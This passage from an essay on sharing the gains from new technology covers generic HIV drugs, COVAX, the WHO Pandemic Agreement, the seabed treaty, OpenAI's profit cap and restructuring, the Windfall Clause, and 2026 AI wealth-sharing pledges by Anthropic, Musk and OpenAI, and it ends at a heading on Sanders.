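Someone still had to pay for cheap drugs. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR, an American programme to spend $15 billion on HIV over five years. It bought mostly branded drugs at first, but 't Hoen and colleagues report that generics rose from 15 per cent of its antiretroviral purchases in 2005 to 89 per cent in 2008, which saved about $323 million. PEPFAR is one of the better examples of generosity by a powerful state. African patients could not force the United States to help, although Bush had the support of many evangelical voters, and some officials feared that AIDS would destabilise whole countries.

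Large treatment programmes in Africa began around 2004, about eight years after patients in rich countries had started on the new drug combinations. UN estimates imply that AIDS killed well over 10 million people in the meantime, most of them in Africa. Cheaper drugs would not have saved them all, since many places lacked clinics and some governments obstructed treatment. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that his government's delays led to more than 330,000 deaths. Around 2010, more than five million people in developing countries were on treatment, but over nine million others still urgently needed it.

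### Aid cuts and a new injection

By 2026, 32.1 million people were receiving treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). But international HIV aid fell by 18 per cent in 2025 as part of wider cuts in foreign aid. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that about 446,000 fewer people received preventive drugs that year than in 2024. Foreign sources provide 80 per cent of HIV funding in Uganda and up to 98 per cent in Nigeria. Donors can stop paying for the drugs at any time, even though generic makers will still know how to make them.

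The cuts came just as a much better preventive drug appeared. Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is injected only twice a year and prevented 96 to 100 per cent of infections in large trials. Gilead launched it for prevention in the United States in June 2025 at a list price of $28,218 a year, while the generic version should cost about $40 a year.

Gilead made the low price possible by licensing the drug early. In October 2024, it let six manufacturers make the drug without paying royalties and sell it in 120 countries, according to Cullinan's *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (2026). American regulators approved the first generic only 16 months after Gilead's own product. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced the first delivery, to Zambia, in November 2026.

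Gilead did this voluntarily, but it had seen what happened to the companies that sued South Africa. Its licence also protects its most profitable markets. The licence leaves out Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, although volunteers in all four countries took part in the trials.

A licence does not guarantee supply either. New users must take four tablets with their first injections, and Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that generic makers have little reason to produce tablets that each person needs only once. Gilead told the campaigners that supplying the tablets was now the licensees' responsibility. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, and Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that demand far exceeds Gilead's own supply.

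### What COVAX promised and delivered

COVAX was an attempt to avoid another long delay. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world, with donors paying for 92 poorer countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the population of each participating country.

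COVAX supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi credits it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries. But much of this help came late, as COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

The early doses of COVID-19 vaccine went mainly to richer countries. In April 2021 the WHO counted about 700 million doses given worldwide. High-income and upper-middle-income countries had used more than 87 per cent of them, and low-income countries 0.2 per cent. Almost one person in four in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries.

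COVAX had little money at first, while rich governments ordered directly from the manufacturers. Canada reserved enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. Like the rich countries, India put its own citizens first, and it stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 during a severe wave of infections.

Rich governments could fairly reply that their early orders paid for research and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. This is a good argument for letting them go first, but a much weaker one for giving healthy adults a third dose before nurses elsewhere had received their first. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in the first year of vaccination, and that nearly 600,000 more people would have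 lived if every country had reached the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021.

### Doses and know-how

Companies and governments were more willing to share doses than the ability to make them. The WHO created a pool for patents and know-how in May 2020, but no major vaccine maker joined it. That October, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. The United States supported a suspension for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. The WTO agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce. The measure made it easier to export vaccines produced without the patent holder's consent, but did not require anyone to reveal trade secrets.

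Opponents of the waiver argued, with some justification, that patents were not the main obstacle. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but other companies still lacked its manufacturing methods, trained staff and special ingredients. This is a reason to share know-how as well as patents. Moderna and Pfizer both declined to help a WHO-backed centre in South Africa. The centre's scientists copied Moderna's vaccine from public information by early 2022, too late to produce it for the pandemic.

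Donating doses is benefit sharing, whereas teaching another company to make the vaccine is closer to power sharing, because that company could use the knowledge to make competing products for years.

Some developers did share production. Oxford University and AstraZeneca licensed their vaccine to the Serum Institute, and AstraZeneca promised to make no profit from it during the pandemic. Researchers in Texas gave an Indian company a vaccine called Corbevax without patenting it. These examples don't show that Pfizer could have done the same without losing revenue, since its vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021.

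### The unfinished pandemic agreement

WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of this and selling the rest at affordable prices. Under this rule, the WHO would have received 140 million of the first 700 million COVID-19 vaccine doses to distribute according to need. By the time the total reached 700 million, COVAX had shipped about 38 million.

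This promise is made before anyone knows which disease will cause the next pandemic or who will make the best vaccine. But everyone knows which countries have large drug industries, so those countries have less reason to want insurance. The Independent reports that Germany and others pushed to make sharing voluntary. Technology transfer was the last point in dispute, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). The final text calls for it only "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse.

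The agreement has not taken effect. Countries must first agree on an annex that sets out how they will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they will receive in return. They can then sign the agreement, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains. The United States took no part in the final talks and, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*, will not be bound by the result.

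Poorer countries have some bargaining power here, because manufacturers need samples from wherever an outbreak begins. In 2007, Indonesia withheld bird flu samples after learning that foreign companies might use them to make vaccines it could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO agreement on sharing influenza vaccines. African governments now want to keep control of samples and data until a manufacturer signs a binding contract. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU prefers to build on existing databases and fears that strict contracts at the research stage would slow research.

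The bargaining power may be shrinking because laboratories can now work from a virus's genetic sequence, and some negotiators argue that companies will obtain the sequence anyway. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it.

In May 2026, governments gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that in November a co-chair of the talks spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target.

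### Benefits that spread without a decision

Most inventions spread without treaties or donors. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest goes to customers through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus reasoned that rising productivity would raise profits if innovators kept the gains from new technology, and would lower prices if competition passed those gains on. He estimated from data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001 that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain. He assumed that these extra profits shrink by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up. An innovation that saves society $100 a year would thus earn its inventor $7 in the first year and less than $1 in the tenth, though society would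 still be saving $100 a year.

The exact figure depends on that assumed rate and, as an average, can hide some very profitable monopolies. But Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena also found a small share for HIV drugs. They estimated in 2006 that the makers kept about 5 per cent of the drugs' total value, mainly because the extra years of life were worth so much to American patients. Nordhaus measured how producers and customers divided the gains, without measuring how many people became customers. An inventor can therefore capture little of a technology's value even when millions of people can't afford it and get nothing.

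*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) traces how 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread between countries over two centuries. For each technology, it plots use over time in each country and compares the curves. A curve with the same shape that starts 40 years later means the technology arrived 40 years late. A curve that stays lower, even after allowing for the late start and the country's income, means people use the technology less intensively.

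They found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they first get new technologies but widened in how much they use them. On average, early spinning machines reached a country more than a century after their invention, while the internet took less than a decade. Yet Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people still lack internet access. Even open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, are of little use to someone without a computer or electricity.

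Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns can account for most of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Late arrival of technologies mattered more in the nineteenth century, while less intensive use mattered more in the twentieth. Wider use alone might not have closed the gap, because poor schooling or bad government could have held back both technology and income.

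## The deep-seabed treaty and OpenAI's profit cap

The Pandemic Agreement includes an advance promise, made before anyone knows who will have a gain to share. Two older promises of this kind were more ambitious. In a 1982 UN treaty, governments promised to share the minerals of the deep ocean floor, and in 2019 OpenAI promised its nonprofit all returns above a limit. Governments rewrote the first promise in 1994 and OpenAI replaced the second in 2025, both before there was anything to share.

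### Why an early promise is cheap

Suppose ten companies are competing for a technology that will earn the winner $1 trillion, and each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. They consider a rule that the winner must give up a fifth of the prize, or $200 billion.

If the nine losers divide the money, each of the ten companies starts with a 10 per cent chance of paying $200 billion and a 90 per cent chance of receiving about $22 billion, so the rule costs it nothing on average and reduces its risk. If the money goes to the public instead, the rule costs each company $20 billion on average. Some might accept that in return for easier recruitment or friendlier regulators.

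Once one company has won, the rule costs it the full $200 billion, so it has ten times as much reason to escape the promise as it had to avoid making it. If a company had a 60 per cent chance of winning, a promise to the public would have an expected cost of $120 billion even before the winner was known.

### The common heritage of mankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters belong to everyone. Parts of it are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and some experts expected mining to make fortunes. In 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty that would use seabed royalties to help poor countries, and the UN General Assembly declared the area "the common heritage of mankind", with no votes against.

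The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 turned this principle into rules. No country could claim the deep seabed, and an International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the proceeds, with special attention to poor countries. A company that wanted a site had to find two of equal value. The Authority would keep one for poor countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

The convention also required companies to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Poor countries that mined a reserved site had the same right to buy. The convention therefore promised to share power as well as benefits.

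The United States voted against the convention, and Reagan refused to sign it. He objected to the forced sale of technology, the limits on production, the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council, and the power of other countries to later amend the mining rules without American consent. He accepted most of the rest of the treaty, including its rules on navigation.

Nobody knew how much the nodules were worth, but only a few rich countries had companies that could mine them. The United States could therefore expect to pay money that would mostly go to other UN members. Promising in advance to share profits is easier when countries don't know which of them will earn the profits, and in this case they had a good idea.

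### What the 1994 agreement removed

By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but almost all of them were developing countries. The Authority would have had little money and no members with advanced mining technology. Metal prices had also fallen, so mining seemed decades away, and many governments had become more favourable to free markets. Governments negotiated a 1994 agreement that changed the mining rules.

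| | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise and some poor countries if the market does not supply it | Buyers must use the open market or joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine with loans and guarantees | Members have no duty to finance it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Payments by miners | Fixed in the treaty; under one option, 5 per cent of the metals' value for ten years and 12 per cent afterwards | To be set later, at rates similar to those for mining on land |
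| Production | Limited, to protect mines on land | No such limit |
| American influence | No assured seat on the council | An assured seat if the United States joins, and more ways for small groups of members to block decisions |

Under the 1982 option, the operator of a mine producing metals worth $500 million a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year later. The 1994 agreement kept the principle of common heritage and the reserved sites, but did not set the amount to be shared. In return, Germany, Japan, Britain and most other rich countries joined. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the treaty.

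The original promise had bound few of the countries that would have had to keep it, so rewriting it was not simply a betrayal. A smaller promise that bound more of them may have been worth more.

### Mining without the Authority

As of late 2026, nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has no royalties to share. It has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but in 2026 its members were still negotiating the mining rules, including the royalty. Dozens of countries want a pause because mining could damage ecosystems that scientists barely understand.

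The United States has its own licensing system under a 1980 law, which Congress meant to apply only until a treaty took effect. The law also taxed seabed minerals at 0.75 per cent of their value and reserved the money for sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined any of these minerals.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under this law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. In January 2026 the government allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining together, and the firm filed a larger application. The firm had been planning to start production in late 2027. The area it wants includes a site that the Authority had reserved for poor countries and that the firm explored under Nauru's sponsorship.

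The executive order asked officials to study whether sharing some benefits internationally would be feasible, but American law does not require it. The Authority and several governments, including China's, objected that no country may license mining there on its own. The United States replies that it never joined the treaty and that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas.

### The cap on OpenAI's investors

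OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but found that it needed billions of dollars for computing. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

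The promise was looser than it sounded. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately, expected later caps to be lower, and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors, and news organisations reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be more than six times as high after ten.

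OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control as well as the caps. It dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. On 28 October 2025 it completed what it called a recapitalisation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of a new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

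### Who wanted the cap gone

OpenAI and its investors pressed for the change. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment once the plan was settled. Microsoft, which could have blocked the plan, agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

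Former employees, Nobel laureates and civil society leaders opposed OpenAI's restructuring in an open letter, "Not for Private Gain". They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a company that might build AGI (Obsolete, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*). A separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, sued and lost (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

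The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that a cap of 100 times the investment would stop OpenAI from raising money. Obsolete adds that the caps matter only if the company does extremely well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought this was possible. This is a good argument about the early investors, but later ones had much lower caps. A limit of five or ten times their money could affect their decision even if they didn't expect OpenAI to build AGI.

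### What the nonprofit gained and lost

American law requires anyone who buys a charity's assets for private gain to pay their full market value, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains. The difficulty was to value a claim on profits that might never exist. The table compares the two arrangements for a company worth $500 billion, OpenAI's approximate value at the time, and for one worth ten times as much. It assumes that:

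- the company's value equals the money its owners will eventually receive
- investors and employees would have been paid up to their caps before the nonprofit received anything
- the Foundation's 26 per cent is never diluted, and the warrant is left out

OpenAI has not published the sum of the caps. The columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion, but OpenAI has raised more money since, so the table uses two totals.

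| The nonprofit's share | Company worth $500 billion | Company worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement, caps total $300 billion | $200 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| Old arrangement, caps total $1 trillion | Nothing | $4 trillion |
| New arrangement, 26 per cent | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and it provides money sooner, as Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone*. But if AI creates enormous wealth, which is the scenario the cap was meant for, the nonprofit loses about $3 trillion. The warrant would recover only part of this. Obsolete cites a report that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion.

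The comparison depends heavily on the reported 20 per cent yearly increase in the caps. If the increase applied to every investor and none had been paid in the meantime, caps of $300 billion would grow to about $3.9 trillion in 14 years. The nonprofit would then get less from a $5 trillion company under the old arrangement than under the new one. OpenAI may therefore have greatly weakened its promise to the nonprofit before it formally abandoned the cap.

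Defenders can also argue that 26 per cent of a larger company may be worth more than most of a smaller one. This is possible if OpenAI could not have raised enough money under the old arrangement. For it to hold at $5 trillion, though, the company would have to be more than three times as large as it would have been under that arrangement, whichever size of cap is assumed.

### Control after the recapitalisation

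The attorneys general won more for the nonprofit's control of the company than for its finances. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

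These powers matter only if the Foundation is willing to use them. At the start, every Foundation director except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board may even give up the special shares that give it control of the company. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before weakening its control rights, which leaves the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

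The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. It then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is only 0.6 per cent of its holdings and 4 per cent of the $25 billion it has promised for health and protection against AI risks.

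In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares and spend the money. It would also add many shareholders who never agreed to a limit on their returns, so a new cap would be even harder to introduce.

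### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a promise that any AI company could make now to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. The donation would be calculated in brackets, like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

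| Profits as a share of world output | Share of these profits donated | Amount owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The company would owe $488 billion a year, slightly less than a tenth of its profits. At today's world output of more than $110 trillion, a company would start donating once its profits reached roughly $110 billion, about what Apple earned in 2025. Its donations would stay very small until its profits were ten times higher.

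The promise appeals to a company mainly because it costs little at signing. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that the company has a 1 per cent chance of such profits, and they discount future payments at about 10 per cent a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. With a discount rate of exactly 10 per cent, the expected cost is nearer $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

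They also expect the clause to improve a company's reputation and reduce popular pressure for drastic measures against it. They think American law would allow it, because courts judge a company's decisions by what it knew at the time. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was small, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The options were reasonable pay when granted, and a promise to donate could likewise be reasonable when a company makes it.

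One objection to the clause is that governments should tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes may be better, but reply that a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They have a weaker answer to the worry that a company would find loopholes or openly break its promise. No AI company is known to have signed the clause, although in 2026 several, including Anthropic, made other offers to share AI wealth.

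### A race with a promise attached

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest another reason to sign, which is that the clause could make the race to build AI less dangerous. They add it to an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without any precautions.
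2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety.
3. The company with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 minus their "enmity". An enmity of 0.5 means that they consider a competitor's victory half as bad as a disaster.

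If the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster, because more caution would let its competitor win.

The clause makes the winner donate part of the prize to good causes. Suppose the winner must donate all of it, and the companies consider this only 0.2 times as bad as a disaster. Winning is then no better than losing, so no company cuts corners. The disaster risk disappears and each company gets 0.8. Without the clause, the leader could expect 0.4 and its competitor 0.2.

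Companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, for example because there are many competitors or they are close together. To stop some companies from waiting for others to sign, Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, which means a single refusal can keep it from taking effect.

They also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas seem to support this less well when the promise is large. In the example, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe and still win, so it gets 1 without the clause and only 0.8 with it. If two companies' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the range in their main example, each should sign beforehand because it expects 0.8 with the clause and about 0.58 without it. But the leader has a 64 per cent chance of ending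 up more than 0.4 ahead and preferring to withdraw. Even a leader with a small advantage would like to weaken the clause. If it were 0.2 ahead, donating 65 per cent of the prize would be enough to keep it safe, and it would get 0.87.

The model also leaves out governments, shared victories and the possibility that the winner breaks its promise. It is a good argument for signing early, but it gives little reason to expect a company far in the lead to keep its word voluntarily.

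### What would have held the promises

The seabed promise failed because the countries with mining companies could refuse to join. A treaty can bind only the countries that accept it, so its supporters needed to offer the United States something it could not get alone. The only such thing they had was secure legal title, because the treaty bars its members from recognising seabed claims made outside it. The Metals Company relies on a Swiss-based offshore contractor and plans to process nodules in Japan. If Switzerland and Japan refused to let their companies take part, mining under an American licence would be much harder, which could still protect part of the promise.

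OpenAI's promise could be broken for a different reason. The nonprofit's board was supposed to protect the public's claim, but it also had the power to exchange it, and it unanimously approved the recapitalisation. The intended beneficiaries were all of humanity, but under Delaware law they were represented by the attorney general of a state with about a million people. Investors had money that OpenAI needed, and they could hold it back until they got better terms.

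A stronger version would have given the claim on excess profits to a separate trust in 2019. OpenAI could not have appointed the trustees, who would have had a duty to refuse any exchange that reduced the public's share in the most successful outcomes. OpenAI could have written fixed caps into its investors' contracts and published the caps. It would have raised money on those terms when its prospects were uncertain and the investors had less to lose by accepting them. This arrangement would probably have survived the pressure of 2025, because courts could have enforced it, but it would have been weaker against a company powerful enough to ignore the courts.

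## Offers and demands to share AI wealth in 2026

It is easy to promise to share a windfall when nobody knows who will receive it, but by late 2026 some AI companies had a great deal to give up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That autumn, Anthropic and Elon Musk offered to give away stock worth tens of billions of dollars. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed taking half of the largest AI companies for the public, and President Trump urged companies to pay people who live near their data centres.

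The comparisons below assume that a fund pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill, and divides the money equally among 345 million Americans. Anthropic has not promised to do either.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The money could go to charities or directly to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. By the time the company went public, it had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $3.5 billion, or about $10 for each American.

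The fund could grow much larger, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by 50 per cent. These increases count from the offering price, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (*米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and would have to reach $124.50 before the board could make the first addition.

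The rule as announced could mean two things. Suppose Anthropic's value rises tenfold, to $15 trillion. If each step requires a 50 per cent rise on the previous step, the company passes five steps, the fund can reach 15 per cent, and the yearly payment would be about $330 per American. If each step is a rise of half the original value, the company passes eighteen steps, the fund can reach 41 per cent, and the payment would be about $890. The board could also decline to add anything to the fund.

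Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it controls the shares until the fund gives them or their proceeds away. The company chose this structure over a charity to allow more kinds of giving, but it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the company planned to publish details of the fund's governance in the following months. Until then, the intended beneficiaries have even less protection than those at OpenAI, where a nonprofit held a separate claim on the profits.

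Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion. Together the gifts would total about $112 billion, enough to pay each American $16 a year. With other earlier pledges and the new fund, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, which would raise the annual payment to about $43.

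### How the founders can give away shares and keep control

Founders who give away ordinary shares usually give away votes as well, which may be one reason so many signatories of the Giving Pledge have held on to theirs. Anthropic's founders will not face this choice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes several classes of stock that separate ownership from votes:

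- **Class A** is the ordinary stock that the public can buy. Its holders get one vote per share, but together they never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no right to any profits.
- **Class T** is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect a majority of the board.
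- **Class N** carries the same right to profits as Class A but almost no votes. Amazon and Google hold this stock, and so does the Public Benefit Fund.

The founders could therefore give away nearly all their wealth and still outvote every other shareholder on most questions. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

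The trust is the main check on the founders because the directors it elects can outvote the others on the board. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who promised to give away most of the money will also have the final say over the company as long as enough of them stay.

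This arrangement should make the pledges easier to keep, because a founder who gives away shares loses only money. It may also protect Anthropic's safety commitments from shareholders who want faster profits. But it means that even a very large gift would share benefits without sharing power. Someone paid by the fund would have no vote on how Anthropic develops or sells its models.

### A SpaceX share for each American child

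Musk has offered to give people shares directly. His rocket company, SpaceX, also owns his AI business, xAI. In October 2026 he promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put this gift at about 1 per cent of his SpaceX holdings. On 25 November Musk raised the promise to two shares, one from himself and one from SpaceX. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, valued the gift at about $18.35 billion if all 72 million American minors receive it.

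The shares will go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, reports that nearly 70 million of these accounts exist, but SpaceX has promised shares only to "currently active" ones. The company has not explained whether accounts that parents have yet to claim count as active. It planned to transfer its shares in December 2026, and Musk will add his in June 2027, when he can dispose of his stock.

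Each child would receive about $255 at the price on the day of the announcement. Musk has since promised another share every year, worth about $127. A child who received one at every age from birth to 17 would have 18 shares, worth about $2,300 at the same price. He has not explained how the yearly gift would work. SpaceX's share price fell by about 13 per cent between his October promise and the November one.

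SpaceX will create new shares for its half of the gift, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. Musk owns about 45 per cent of the company, so other investors will bear roughly $4.9 billion of the $8.9 billion cost. Musk chose to make the gift, but the other investors did not, although each loses only about 0.5 per cent of their holding's value.

Children own the shares, so Musk cannot take them back. In this respect his offer is stronger than a yearly cheque, but it gives the children almost no influence over SpaceX. Musk controls about 82 per cent of the votes because some SpaceX shares carry ten votes each. If all 140 million donated shares were ordinary shares and every family voted the same way, the families would have less than 0.25 per cent of the votes. Families also generally cannot sell the donated shares until five years have passed or the account's childhood period ends,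 whichever comes first.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The paper left companies and policymakers to decide the fund's size. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, recounts later reports that OpenAI suggested large AI companies, including itself, each give the government 5 per cent of their stock, and that Altman rejected such a plan in private.

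A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion and could pay each American about $7 a year. The same stake in ten such companies could pay about $70. The proposal would therefore need a far larger stake, or far more valuable companies, to make much difference to people who had lost their wages.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested taxing AI companies or raising capital gains taxes to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Such taxes would make sharing compulsory for all companies, including his own. A company could still support the principle now and oppose a particular tax later.

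In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public fund because a government with a stake in them might shield them from regulation and foreign competition. The worry is plausible, because a rule that lowered a company's share price would also lower the value of the government's fund. Norway's fund avoids much of this conflict by investing abroad in thousands of companies.

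### Sanders's claim on half of the companies

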